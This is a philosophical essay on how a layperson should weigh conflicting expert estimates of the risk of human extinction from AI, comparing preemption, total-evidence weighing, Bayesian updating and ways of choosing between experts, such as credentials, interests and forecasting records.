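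Grundmann still lets the patient refuse the pills, on domain-independent grounds. If doctors prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, the patient would have heard about it, so this doctor is presumably at odds with the profession. Likewise, someone who knows no meteorology can reject a forecast of falling potatoes because it conflicts with physics. Grundmann finds that a layperson can reject six of eight outrageous claims on such grounds. The doctor's prescription and a pastor's claim that women are morally inferior to men are harder, because a layperson in an isolated community might be unable to learn what other experts think. Grundmann accepts that a layperson in such a community would be rational to believe the doctor.

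Dissent among experts therefore matters a great deal on this account. Grundmann discusses Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California who denied that a virus causes AIDS. Duesberg published this view in leading journals, and his colleagues considered and rejected his arguments. His influence on the South African government nonetheless contributed to its failure to provide antiretroviral drugs, which led to hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. A layperson who knew no virology could have rejected Duesberg's view because his colleagues had.

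This test disqualifies all four researchers, since each one's estimate is rejected by the other three. If you instead ask only which side of 50% each researcher is on, the one at 70% is outnumbered three to one. But that majority includes estimates of both 0.1% and 20%, which differ by a factor of about 250 in the odds. An estimate of 70% is also not fringe in every group. Nine of the 59 safety leaders gave at least that figure, although their question also covered disempowerment. Colleagues' dissent can justify rejecting a lone expert's estimate when the colleagues agree with one another, but these three do not.

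### Two authorities at once

If you apply Zagzebski's thesis to one researcher at a time, you end up with the last estimate you heard. Suppose you start at 2% and the researcher at 5% speaks first. You set your reasons aside and adopt 5%, solely because this researcher holds it. Then the researcher at 20% speaks. Your only reason for 5% was the first researcher's opinion, which is now one of your "other reasons", so the new opinion replaces it and you move to 20%. In the opposite order, you would have ended at 5%. If they speak together, each opinion replaces the other, and you have no reason left to hold any number.

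Conflict between authorities cannot arise with what Jäger calls a unique authority, who has no superiors or equals in the field. For other authorities, Lackey treats such conflict as an objection to preemption. Withholding belief seems wrong if one opinion has much better support, but choosing that opinion requires weighing the evidence, which is not allowed under the preemption thesis.

Zagzebski offers no formula for resolving disagreement and leaves each conscientious person to decide which beliefs to keep and which to leave open. Conflicting testimony is one source of what Zagzebski calls dissonance, a clash between states of mind. Some dissonance disappears at once, as when you seem to remember turning off the sprinklers but then hear them come on. Resolving the rest takes reflection, and a layperson with four conflicting estimates of extinction risk would need to reflect a good deal.

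The thesis needs a repair, and there are three candidates:

- The conflict cancels the researchers' authority on this question, so preemption no longer applies.
- Each researcher's opinion displaces your own reasons but leaves the other researchers' opinions in place.
- Authority belongs to the research community, which here has no single view to hand over.

### Cancelling the researchers' authority

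Zagzebski's theory allows for cancellation, because you can withdraw your judgment that someone is an authority. Her test of surviving reflection also supports it, since a belief taken from one researcher may not survive learning that three others reject it. *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) also distinguishes authority from expertise. Someone's authority on a question depends on how well founded their belief about it is, so a researcher could be an expert on AI and still have no authority on extinction risk.

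An argument from even splits gives more direct support. Suppose 100 researchers answer yes or no to whether AI will cause human extinction this century, and 50 say yes. Whatever happens, 50 of them are right, so the answer of a researcher picked at random is no more likely to be right than a coin toss.

But a group whose members are right only half the time on average can include a reliable subgroup. Suppose 40 of the researchers are right about questions like this 95% of the time, and the other 60 only 20% of the time. On average, 38 of the 40 and 12 of the 60 will be right, for a total of 50 again. Lackey notes the same possibility in moral disputes, where one side may be right and reliable however many people oppose it.

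A divided field can therefore contain people who are much better placed than you to judge the question. But they are authorities for you only if you have reason to regard them as authorities, and you can't tell from the split who the 40 are. As Lackey points out, if we can't identify the experts, we are no better off than if there were none. So the argument for cancellation holds until some independent sign distinguishes one researcher from another.

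Another weakness of the argument is that it needs a yes-or-no question, while the researchers in the four-expert example gave probabilities. If the question is whether the risk is above 10%, they split two against two, and their average accuracy is one half. If the question is whether it is above 1%, three say yes and one says no, so their average accuracy is three quarters or one quarter, depending on who is right, and the argument no longer shows that the group does no better than a coin toss. But a researcher's authority can't sensibly depend on which threshold someone chose.

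Small differences are also a problem. If any difference in credence counts as disagreement, two researchers who put the risk at 5% and 6% cancel each other's authority, even though a layperson could adopt either number without much worry. A defender could reply that only large disagreements cancel authority, but would then have to say how large.

If the four researchers lose their authority, preemption no longer stops the layperson from using the reasons behind the 2% guess. But the researchers may keep their authority on some questions. Lackey describes Alvin Goldman's distinction between the primary questions that a field tries to answer and secondary questions about what evidence and arguments exist. People who disagree about abortion mostly agree on which considerations matter, such as whether a fetus is a person. The four researchers may likewise agree that extinction risk depends on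 whether people can control AI systems more capable than themselves, and a layperson could still defer to them on that. They may not agree even on this, though, since most of the experts in Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence.

### Keeping only the experts' opinions

Grundmann's account of defeat suggests a less drastic repair. An expert's opinion undercuts your own assessment of the domain-specific evidence. What another expert thinks is a social fact that you can learn without any training in AI, and Grundmann counts such facts among the domain-independent reasons that remain usable. So one researcher's opinion displaces your own assessment of the evidence but not the other researchers' opinions.

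Grundmann's *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* develops a similar idea for peers, who have the same evidence and equal competence. Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get shares of $43 and $45. Neither can now rely on their own arithmetic, even if it was correct, because each has at least an even chance of having made the mistake. The only evidence left is that one competent person believes $43 and another believes $45, so both should suspend judgment. If one peer has a credence of 95% in some claim and the other 45%, the remaining evidence supports 70%, halfway between. The result can also be higher than both credences. If both friends get $43, one 95% sure and the other 91%, each should become surer than before, because their agreement makes a slip less likely.

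In these cases, the people who disagree revise their own beliefs, whereas our layperson is listening to a disagreement among people who know more. The argument about Bryan's sum does not apply directly here, because it assumed that the authority's judgment was probably rational. If the evidence supports only one number, at most one of the four researchers has found it, and if the layperson has no reason to favor one researcher over another, each has at most a one in four chance of having found it.

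Your own assessment is even less likely to be right. You are a fifth person with a fifth answer and less competence than the others, so your chance of being right is below one in five. Whichever of them is right, even trained people have mostly misread this evidence, so your reasons for your answer do little to support it. The calculation is rough for probabilities, since 2% and 5% might both be close enough to count as right, but it still gives a layperson little reason to trust their own guess.

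On this approach, the layperson's starting point should make no difference. Two people who first guessed 2% and 60% should end up with the same credence if they hear the same four researchers and know the same facts about them. But if the researchers' conflict cancels their authority, the two may go back to their guesses and remain far apart.

In a brief discussion of conflicting authorities, Constantin and Grundmann recommend suspending judgment when two authorities give probabilities equally far above and below 50%. They allow that splitting the difference may be better when the distances are unequal. They also think preemption explains one case better than the total-evidence view does. Suppose two authorities disagree, and you know that most others agree with each other, but not which answer they accept. In that case you should suspend judgment. A defender of the total-evidence view could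 say the conflict shows that the subject is beyond anyone's competence, but the wide agreement suggests otherwise. Preemption offers a simpler explanation, that you should suspend judgment because your own reasons no longer count and the two opinions you know about balance each other.

How far the researchers' views displace your own reasons also depends on how good your evidence of their competence is. Grundmann describes Harvey, who is very sure of his calculation that 13 times 13 is 169 and then learns that Simon got 159. Harvey has only overheard people saying that Simon is good at arithmetic. That evidence is too weak to displace his calculation. Credentials in AI are good evidence that someone can build AI systems, but weaker evidence that they can estimate extinction risk. Hexsel counts people as experts only if they have a substantial number of true beliefs in their field, and accepts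 that most philosophers probably fail this test. Nobody has a record of correct forecasts about human extinction, so the researchers' views may displace your reasons only in part.

### Treating the field as the authority

According to Jäger, scientific communities and teams of specialists can have authority, as individuals can. Jäger cites Levy's stronger claim that epistemic authorities consist in a distributed network of people. Zagzebski also extends authority to communities, especially religious ones that preserve their founders' insights. Grundmann's treatment of Duesberg fits these views, because the verdict of Duesberg's colleagues overrides his own.

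If authority belongs to the field, none of the four researchers can give you the field's view, because it has not reached one. The 5% median from the 2023 survey can't preempt your own reasoning the way an authority's judgment can. An authority's judgment is preemptive because the authority has already assessed your reasons better than you could, but the median is only the middle of many separate answers, and nobody reached it by weighing all the evidence. It is also unclear which community should count, since the safety leaders' median was five times as high.

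The layperson could also defer to the field's lack of a settled view. If a doctor examined a lump and said that nobody could tell yet whether it was malignant, you would not return to your earlier hunch of 30%. A field that has studied a question without settling it may deserve similar deference, which would favour suspending judgment over returning to 2%. The comparison is imperfect because the doctor has concluded that the evidence is insufficient, while each of the four researchers has drawn a definite conclusion from it.

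### Probabilities and weaker forms of preemption

None of the three repairs resolves Jäger's difficulty with graded belief, which is that Bayes' rule does not necessarily take you to the authority's number. The layperson at 2% starts from odds of 1 to 49. Suppose this layperson thinks a researcher is four times as likely to say 20% if AI will in fact cause extinction as if it will not. Hearing that estimate then multiplies the layperson's odds by four, to 4 to 49, or about 7.5%. To reach 20%, the layperson would have to think the researcher about twelve times as likely to say it.

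A defender of preemption can answer that the calculation starts from 2%, which rests on reasons the researcher has already assessed. With a single authority this may be enough, since the layperson can adopt the authority's number. With four authorities there is no single number to adopt, and Bayes' rule cannot combine the four estimates without a starting credence, which the layperson no longer has under preemption. The layperson needs either another way to combine them or a starting credence that does not depend on the excluded reasons.

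In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger proposes a "Socratic" approach, in which an authority also helps you see how good your own reasons are. This can work even when authorities disagree. The researchers who estimate 5% and 20% could both explain why an off switch might fail, and you would understand the question better without having to adopt either number.

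Several philosophers, including Jäger, accept preemption only in limited circumstances, for example when a layperson knows nothing about a subject and knows that the authority is highly reliable. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* (2021) criticises these qualified versions. It argues that some cannot explain how a layperson could ever rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Others can, but they fail to account either for how far the justification of one belief depends on a person's other beliefs, or for "control reasons", which help laypeople keep a check on authorities.

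Grundmann's separation of domain-specific from domain-independent reasons faces a similar worry. If you know that AI companies are racing one another, you have a reason both to distrust a company researcher who gives a low estimate and to think that the risk is high. Grundmann would let you use this knowledge to judge the researcher but not the risk. Yet distrusting the low estimate will raise your credence in extinction, so the separation is hard to maintain in practice.

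### What to leave out and what remains

Letting expert opinions replace the layperson's own reasons, but not each other, seems the best of the three repairs. It doesn't make authority depend on the threshold in the question or require the field to have a collective view, and it gives the layperson definite instructions. The layperson should give no weight to the 2% guess, the argument about off switches or the feeling that 70% is absurd, except to the extent that the evidence of the researchers' competence is weak. That leaves the four estimates, whatever the layperson can find out about the people who gave them, and any relevant evidence from outside the researchers' field.

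Preemption does not determine how much weight each estimate should get. A layperson who averages all four equally gets about 24%. Another who has found domain-independent reasons to trust only the researchers at 0.1% and 5% averages those two and gets about 2.6%, and both have followed the rule.

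## Weighing expert opinion as part of the total evidence

The total-evidence view tells the layperson to weigh expert opinion, but it offers only limited help in choosing these weights. There is a precise method for weighing conflicting reports, but the layperson has to supply the numbers.

### Experts as advisers

Lackey compares the layperson to a juror. The prosecution and the defence often call experts who contradict each other, and the jurors weigh this testimony along with the other evidence. Nobody tells jurors to replace their own reasons with an expert's belief, which would leave them little to decide. Lackey holds that we should always treat experts this way, even when their testimony settles the matter. On this view, conflict between experts raises no special puzzle, because a second opinion is more evidence to weigh.

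Lackey also uses closed communities to argue against replacing your reasons. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's teachings will survive reflection, because most of the beliefs they reflect with also came from the group. By Zagzebski's second test, the group's leaders are then authorities for that person, whose other evidence no longer counts.

Preemption also leaves you with little evidence to rely on if you lose faith in an authority, because while you trusted them you had no need to listen to their opponents or look for evidence of your own. A layperson who had learned everything about AI from one researcher would have this problem if they discovered that the researcher was dishonest.

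Lackey also thinks that disagreement is less of a problem if experts are advisers. You may be unable to tell which of two experts is right, but you can often tell which one is better at explaining the issues and answering questions. Lackey thinks an expert must be able to do both. In one example, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a colleague's brief verdict. The colleague is competent and the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey argues that the oncologist should not have asserted it flatly, because she could not have answered questions about it.

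These qualities are a weaker guide to whose estimate to believe. A researcher who can say which assumptions would move an estimate from 20% to 5% is more useful to a layperson than one who cannot. But a clear and patient expert can still be wrong, and nobody knows how strongly skill in explaining correlates with accuracy about extinction risk.

Lackey considers the objection that novices are not equipped to treat expert testimony as mere advice. Someone who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue, for example, may have no way to evaluate the answer. Lackey replies that such a person can still have evidence about the scientist's reliability, and may rightly give the testimony enough weight to decide the matter. This is a good reply when there is only one expert, because any sufficiently large weight gives the same result, but when experts disagree, the result depends on exactly how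 much weight each one gets.

### Keeping your own good reasons

Katherine Dormandy, another critic of preemption, focuses on cases where your own reasons support what the authority says. Suppose a botanist leading an Alpine hike tells you that the purple flowers in a meadow are Bavarian gentians, and your reading before the trip had suggested the same. Zagzebski thinks you should base your belief on the botanist's word alone. Dormandy thinks you should base it on all the good reasons you have, and that dropping your own leaves you with a less confident and less stable belief.

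The loss of confidence affects informed amateurs, people who have done some research in a field that non-experts can partly understand. If the flowers are gentians, an amateur who reads about them is likely to find evidence of this besides the botanist's opinion, so finding such evidence makes the belief more probable than the botanist's word alone does.

Dormandy illustrates stability with opinion polls. If 50 of 100 voters favour staying in the European Union, and then ten more voters all favour leaving, support for staying drops from 50% to about 45%. If the first poll had found 50,000 out of 100,000, the same ten answers would make almost no difference. Similarly, a belief that rests on several reasons is harder to upset, because if the botanist turns out to be a fraud, you still have what you read.

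A preemptionist can object that the botanist has probably read the same things, so you are counting them twice. Dormandy replies that your reading is separate information for you, since you would still have it if the botanist were discredited. This explains why your belief would be more stable, but it is less convincing as a reason for more confidence. If you were certain that the botanist was competent and had already considered your reason, it is hard to see why you should be any surer than the botanist.

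Dormandy's position is closer to preemption when your reasons oppose an authority's view. You need not exclude those reasons, but they have no force, because a real authority has presumably considered and rejected them. If they keep some force, the other person is not a full authority for you. An advanced doctoral student, for example, should move towards a supervisor's opinion without simply adopting it.

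Dormandy's distinction is hard to apply to the four researchers. The argument that people can always switch a computer off supports the 0.1% estimate and counts against the 70% estimate. Under the distinction, it would strengthen the first estimate but not weaken the second. The layperson's position is more like the doctoral student's. None of the researchers has earned complete deference, but each should have some influence.

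In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the total-evidence view to AI systems that outperform human experts. Lange argues that users should normally defer to such a system, but withhold or revisit their deference when a comparably reliable authority disagrees.

### Updating on conflicting reports

Bayes' rule tells you how far each report should move you. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, write it in terms of odds:

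new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of the report

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the expert would give this report if AI will cause human extinction, divided by the probability that they would give it if AI will not. A ratio above 1 raises your odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If several experts reached their reports independently, you multiply your odds by the ratio for each report, in any order.

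The likelihood ratio depends on how likely the expert would be to give the warning if the danger were real and if it were not, and not only on how alarming the warning sounds. Suppose a campaigner against AI would have a 90% chance of calling the danger grave if it were real and an 85% chance if it were not. The ratio is about 1.06, so the warning raises a layperson's probability that the danger is real from 2% to only 2.1%. A researcher who has dismissed the danger for years might have a 20% chance of giving the same warning if it were real and a 2% chance if it were not. That ratio is 10, which raises the layperson's probability from 2% to about 17%.

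Suppose two laypeople, who start at 2% and 30%, hear an alarming report with a ratio of 10. They then hear a reassuring report that is either equally weighty (a ratio of 1/10) or weaker (a ratio of 1/2).

| Starting credence | After the alarming report | After an equally weighty reassuring report | After a weaker reassuring report instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 2% | 9% |
| 30% | 81% | 30% | 68% |

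For the layperson at 2%, the starting odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 49, and multiplying that by 1/10 gives 1 to 49 again. The other layperson returns to 30% in the same way. Balanced disagreement among experts therefore leaves people at the probabilities they started with.

The starting view also matters when the disagreement is unbalanced. The second layperson's odds start out 21 times as high as the first's and remain so after any number of reports, provided both people give each report the same ratio. Their percentages converge only if the evidence is overwhelming, and the reports would need a combined ratio of about 1,000 to bring both people above 95%.

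This is the right result if the starting views were well founded, because evidence that points equally in both directions gives nobody a reason to change their view. It is less reassuring when the starting view was only a guess, as in the four-expert example.

If the disagreement itself counts as evidence, people must assign it a likelihood ratio too, and they may reasonably choose different ones. A layperson might think that if AI were safe, nearly all experts would agree that it was, as engineers agree that lifts don't threaten humanity. That person should find the dispute somewhat alarming, whichever side is right. Another layperson might expect experts to argue about any powerful new technology, and would learn nothing from the dispute.

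### What the layperson has to supply

To use the method, a layperson needs a starting credence, a likelihood ratio to weight each expert's opinion, and an estimate of how much the experts' evidence overlaps.

The starting credence should be how likely the layperson thought extinction was before hearing from any expert. Few people have such a credence, because most first heard of the risk when researchers and journalists began to discuss it. Their first guess probably already reflects some expert opinion, which they will count again when they update on the researchers' reports.

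A layperson could instead start from how rarely anything as drastic as extinction happens, as the sceptics did in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. But the concerned group rejected that starting point, so a layperson who adopts it is already taking a side on part of the dispute they wanted the experts to settle.

Choosing weights is no easier. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that you have just met a professor from a distant university. You cannot already have opinions about how likely this person was to hold a given credence, because a minute ago you did not know they existed. Having such opinions about everyone would also be unmanageable. To prepare for whatever two experts might say about two yes-or-no questions, if they gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, you would need to consider more than 300,000 possibilities.

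How an expert's estimate should change your own also depends on where the expert started. If a researcher started at 2% and now says 20%, their evidence has multiplied their odds by about 12. If they started at 50% and now say 20%, it has divided their odds by four. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) shows that you can work out how strong someone's evidence is by dividing out their starting credence, as long as you agree with them about how strongly the evidence bears on the question. Experts sometimes say where they started, as in "I used to think this was unlikely", but published estimates of extinction risk usually give only the current figure.

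Easwaran and colleagues propose a shortcut for people who lack likelihood ratios: multiplying their own odds by the expert's odds. This suits an expert who started at 50%. For extinction risk it gives a strange result, since any estimate below 50% counts as reassuring. A layperson at 2% who heard a researcher say 20% would drop to about 0.5%. Easwaran and colleagues accept that this rule of thumb does not fit every case.

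Finally, the layperson must judge how much evidence the experts share. Two alarming reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, raise a 2% estimate to about 67% if they are independent, but only to about 17% if the second expert is repeating the first. AI researchers read the same papers but also check one another's work, so the right figure is probably somewhere in between, and an outsider can't easily tell where.

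Errors in these inputs can reverse the result. Suppose a layperson would adopt any one of the four researchers' numbers on hearing it alone, and assumes that the researchers have independent evidence and all started from the layperson's own credence. Under Pettigrew and Weisberg's method, extended from two experts to four, a layperson who starts at 2% ends at about 78%, while one who starts at 30% ends at about 0.04%.

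The layperson who started with the lower credence now has the higher one, and both credences are outside the range of the researchers' estimates. Three of the four estimates are alarming compared with 2%, and three are reassuring compared with 30%. At most one of the laypeople can be right about where the researchers started, and probably neither is. Few people would accept either result, but the arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the problem is in the inputs.

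### Does preemption avoid the problem?

A preemptionist can say that this is why laypeople should not weigh evidence at all. Worsnip describes a similar argument. An ideal thinker might give an expert's testimony great weight and their own assessment the small weight it deserves, but real people tend to be overconfident in their own judgment and may do better to give it no weight. If laypeople can't do even this much weighing reliably, they have little hope of estimating several likelihood ratios and correcting them for shared evidence.

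The objection is strong when there is only one expert, because preemption then requires only the judgment that this person is an authority. When experts disagree, preemption also requires judging how much weight each one deserves and how much of their evidence is shared. Someone who takes a simple average of the four researchers' estimates has decided that they deserve equal weight, and someone who uses only the two lowest estimates has given the other two no weight. Someone who treats the four estimates as separate evidence has assumed that the researchers aren't merely echoing one another. A preemptionist layperson can't make these judgments any better than anyone else.

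Under preemption, a layperson doesn't need a starting credence based on their own reading of the evidence. This is an advantage when the experts are evenly balanced, but the preemptionist then needs a way to combine the experts' estimates without Bayes' rule.

### Deferring for the sake of accuracy

A 2021 model of deference from the philosophy journal *Synthese* offers one such way. The model is accuracy-first, meaning that accuracy is the only goal, so the best policy is the one expected to bring your credences closest to the truth, as measured by the Brier score. An authority is anyone you expect to be more accurate than you on a question.

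If you were certain that someone was an authority in this sense, and you had no evidence beyond theirs, you could not expect to improve on their credence, so you should adopt it. If you could reliably spot an expert's mistakes on some question, you would be better placed than the expert to answer it, and they would not be an authority for you there. This is the model's reply to Lackey's suggestion that you might do better by overruling experts when you are certain that they are wrong.

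In practice you can hardly ever be certain that someone is better placed than you. The model therefore uses a weighted average:

new credence = (probability that the expert is better placed × the expert's credence) + (probability that they are not × your own credence)

If you start at 2%, hear a researcher say 20%, and are 90% sure that the researcher is better placed to judge, you move to 18.2%. If you are only 60% sure, you move to 12.8%. Preemption, where you simply adopt the researcher's 20%, is the limiting case in which you are completely sure. In all other cases your own opinion keeps some influence, as the total-evidence view requires. With most ordinary experts that influence is close to zero, but it would be larger for extinction risk, because credentials in AI are weaker evidence of authority on that question.

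If you have evidence that the expert lacks, you should aim for the credence the expert would have after learning it. An amateur detective who finds a clue the police have missed should ask what the chief inspector would think after learning of it, rather than simply adopt the inspector's current opinion. Similarly, a retired civil servant who knows how governments respond to disasters could ask what an AI researcher would think if the researcher knew this too. The answer may be hard to guess, because a clue that seems to point to one suspect may point to another once combined with everything in the police files.

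Under the model, when authorities differ, you should defer to whichever one you expect to be most accurate. The less accurate authorities should defer to that person too, so their disagreement gives you no reason not to. If you can't tell who is most accurate, you weight each authority by the probability that they are. Four researchers who seem equally likely to be the most accurate each get a quarter of the weight, which gives the plain average of about 24%. The layperson's initial 2% doesn't affect the result, so someone who started at 30% would also end up at about 24%.

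This advice assumes that the authorities all have the same evidence, and it has a further problem. Suppose someone would adopt either of two experts' probabilities on hearing it alone, but would average the two if they differed. According to a theorem by Dawid and colleagues, which Pettigrew and Weisberg discuss, this policy is consistent only if that person is certain the experts will never differ.

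To see why, suppose you know that 70% is the highest estimate either expert might give. The first expert says 70%, and you adopt it. Hearing the second expert may then lower your credence but can't raise it. If you expect your credence to fall on average, 70% is already too high.

So you have to give up part of the policy. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that you can still adopt an expert's number when you hear only one, if you multiply odds instead of averaging when experts differ, but then your starting credence matters again. If you prefer to average, you can't simply adopt a single expert's number while you think others may disagree. A layperson who averages, knows that AI researchers are divided, and hears one of them say 70% should adopt a lower number, even before hearing from anyone else.

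## Choosing one expert or group to believe

A layperson who could tell which of the four researchers to believe would not need to combine their estimates. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls this choice the novice/two-expert problem, in which someone without expertise has to decide which of two rival experts is more credible. Goldman traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether an ordinary person can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

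Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for similar checks on people whose claims rest on specialist knowledge, and allows the novice five kinds of evidence:

- the experts' arguments, as far as a novice can judge them
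- agreement from further experts
- credentials and other experts' appraisals
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Novices have trouble judging experts' arguments because only people in the field can tell whether many of the claims are true. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't judge the answers. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that debate performance deserves much weight, since a quack may debate as well as a competent expert. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

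A layperson choosing one researcher to believe has to rely mainly on credentials, interests and track records. Judging the arguments on their merits would mean reasoning for oneself, and counting the experts on each side would mean combining opinions instead of choosing one.

### Choosing without judging the question

Scientists often rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. A layperson who started with an estimate of 2% and used calibration would favour the researchers who estimate 0.1% and 5% over the other two. Grundmann rejects calibration for laypeople because they have few beliefs about a specialist subject, and those beliefs are often false. Calibration would also violate preemption, because a layperson's sense of which estimate is plausible depends on domain-specific reasons.

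A layperson can look up where a researcher trained, who pays them and what they predicted five years ago without having a view about AI. Preemption allows domain-independent reasons like these, so a preemptionist can use them to choose an authority and then adopt that authority's estimate without adjusting it. On the total-evidence view, the layperson uses the same facts to help decide how much weight to give each researcher.

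Either way, the facts have to differ between the experts and have some connection with being right about extinction.

### Credentials

Levy describes Elizabeth Anderson's ranking of expertise, which rises from people with a master's degree to those with a doctorate, then active researchers, then winners of major awards. The ranking helps a layperson set aside people with little training, but it doesn't help them choose between the top experts. Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could be catastrophic, while LeCun is unconvinced.

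An online essay, *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, concludes that the three pioneers deserve more weight than most sources, but that any single expert deserves less weight on extinction risk than on most questions. All three kept working on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, through years when the field made little progress, and events proved them right. Their record is better than that of researchers who backed other approaches. But they chose neural networks largely because these resemble the brain, which is probably not why the networks succeeded, and they did not foresee how fast AI would advance in recent years. The essay's author had a friend who had never found the case for AI safety persuasive until Hinton spoke out in 2023. The author thinks the friend was right to listen but shifted their view too much.

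Levy finds that long-running public disputes usually have people with impressive credentials on both sides. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported those casting doubt on mainstream science. Levy suggests that if credentials clearly favoured one side, people would already have used them to decide whom to believe, and the dispute would probably have ended.

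### Does skill at building AI extend to forecasting its effects?

A ranking of AI researchers would help only if it ranked them by the relevant skill. When Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that people were about to trust the wrong experts. Cowen (2023), in *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, denies that AI researchers are the experts on what AI will do to the world, though he does not question Hinton's ability as an AI researcher.

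Cowen compares AI experts to the public-health experts who dominated decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, although closing schools and businesses caused harms that those experts weren't trained to assess. Judging whether AI threatens humanity requires knowing how different AI systems will interact, and whether they will check one another as human institutions do. This takes political and social science as well as computer science, and Cowen doubts that anyone has yet combined them. He adds that national security specialists, who study how destructive acts spread through a society, had not resigned in large numbers to warn people about AI. He thinks the debate is mostly about priors, the beliefs people held beforehand. Among his own are that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intelligence is not the dominant factor in social affairs.

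Cowen complains that the worried researchers offer no cost-benefit analysis and overlook the downsides of pausing AI research. These points matter for deciding whether to pause, but they don't affect how probable extinction is. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, makes a similar distinction about epidemiologists. Their advice to impose a lockdown includes judgments about the economy, mental health and the relative importance of different harms, none of which epidemiology covers. Estimating the probability of extinction doesn't require judging which harms matter most, so an estimate is less open to this objection than a call to halt AI research.

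An estimate of extinction risk, however, depends on answers to factual questions from several fields. Suppose the researcher who estimates a 20% risk thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds AI more capable than people, a 50% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that everyone dies as a result. Training in AI helps with estimating the first number and, to some extent, the second. The third depends on things like weapons, food supplies and how hard it would be to reach the millions of people who live in remote places. A layperson might accept the researcher's first two numbers but prefer a disaster specialist's 10% for the third, which would lower the estimate from 20% to 4%.

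One reply to Cowen is that his argument applies equally to other experts. Economists have no training in whether engineers can control a system more capable than themselves. Levy discusses epistemic trespassing, in which experts in one field rely on their own assessment to settle questions in another, and considers the results generally unreliable. If forecasting extinction belongs to no established field, AI researchers and economists are both trespassing when they do it. Cowen's argument is then a reason to trust Hinton less but not to trust Cowen more. Cowen partly accepts this, since he admits that it is unclear who the experts on priors are.

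Another reply is that ignorance of AI may be a greater handicap than ignorance of politics. Most educated people know roughly how governments and wars work, and there is a historical record of how often various crises have occurred. Few people outside the field could follow a technical argument about why an AI system might resist correction. The same reply weakens Cowen's point about national security specialists, because they would need to understand AI before they could be alarmed by it.

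Given these replies, AI researchers have authority on part of the question, so it would be a mistake either to accept their estimates completely or to ignore them.

### Interests

Goldman holds that a novice with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert over a clearly biased one. He cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports reached unfavourable conclusions when non-profit organisations had sponsored the research, compared with only 5% when drug companies had. The researchers need not have lied, because interests can distort sincere opinions too.

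A favourable report sponsored by a drug company is weak evidence, while an unfavourable one deserves attention. A layperson can read statements about AI in the same way only if they know which answer would serve the speaker's interests, and this is often unclear.

AI companies have reasons to play the danger down, since customers, investors and regulators might react badly to hearing that a product could kill everyone. They may also have reasons to play it up, because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation sounds valuable, and strict safety rules may burden smaller competitors more. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the risk above 10%, which a cynic can dismiss as marketing, but the same cynic could have dismissed a figure of 0.1% as reassurance for investors. Since a company's interests could explain either figure, they are a reason to rely less on the estimate, but not to revise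 it up or down.

A warning is easier to interpret when the person giving it has sacrificed something to do so. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to warn the public, so money is an unlikely motive. But sincere people can be wrong, and employees who see no danger have no reason to resign in protest and rarely make the news. Someone who has left a career over a belief may also find it harder to give up that belief.

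Advocates have a different interest, because someone who campaigns against AI would lose donors and influence if the danger proved slight. Goldman describes a similar pressure on whole fields of research, whose members may exaggerate their evidence to win funding. Prominent sceptics also have reputations to protect. But advocates often believed in the danger before they had donors or influence to lose, since people who think AI may kill everyone have a reason to work on preventing it. In such cases the interest can't explain how they came to their belief, though it may help explain why they still hold it.

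Grundmann advises laypeople not to follow experts who show signs of bias or vested interest, even if they are generally competent. If applied strictly, this advice would rule out nearly everyone who has publicly estimated extinction risk. Levy finds such accusations on both sides of the climate debate, with contrarians accusing climate scientists of chasing grants and prestige. Levy does not think the pressures on the two sides are equal, but argues that a novice who is seriously unsure whom to trust would struggle to establish that they differ.

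### The persuasion tournament

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. If astronomers keep getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude that they know something, without learning any astronomy. Nobody can build a record of predicting human extinction, so the layperson has to look at how well experts predicted other things.

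The best evidence of this kind comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October, just before the release of ChatGPT, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-run questions it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, and it also offered prizes for persuasive explanations. Even so, the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds.

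The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts' figure is about eight times as high.

Both groups' names are somewhat misleading. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement takes a strong interest in extinction risk. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants also complained that the organisers had been lax about who counted as a superforecaster.

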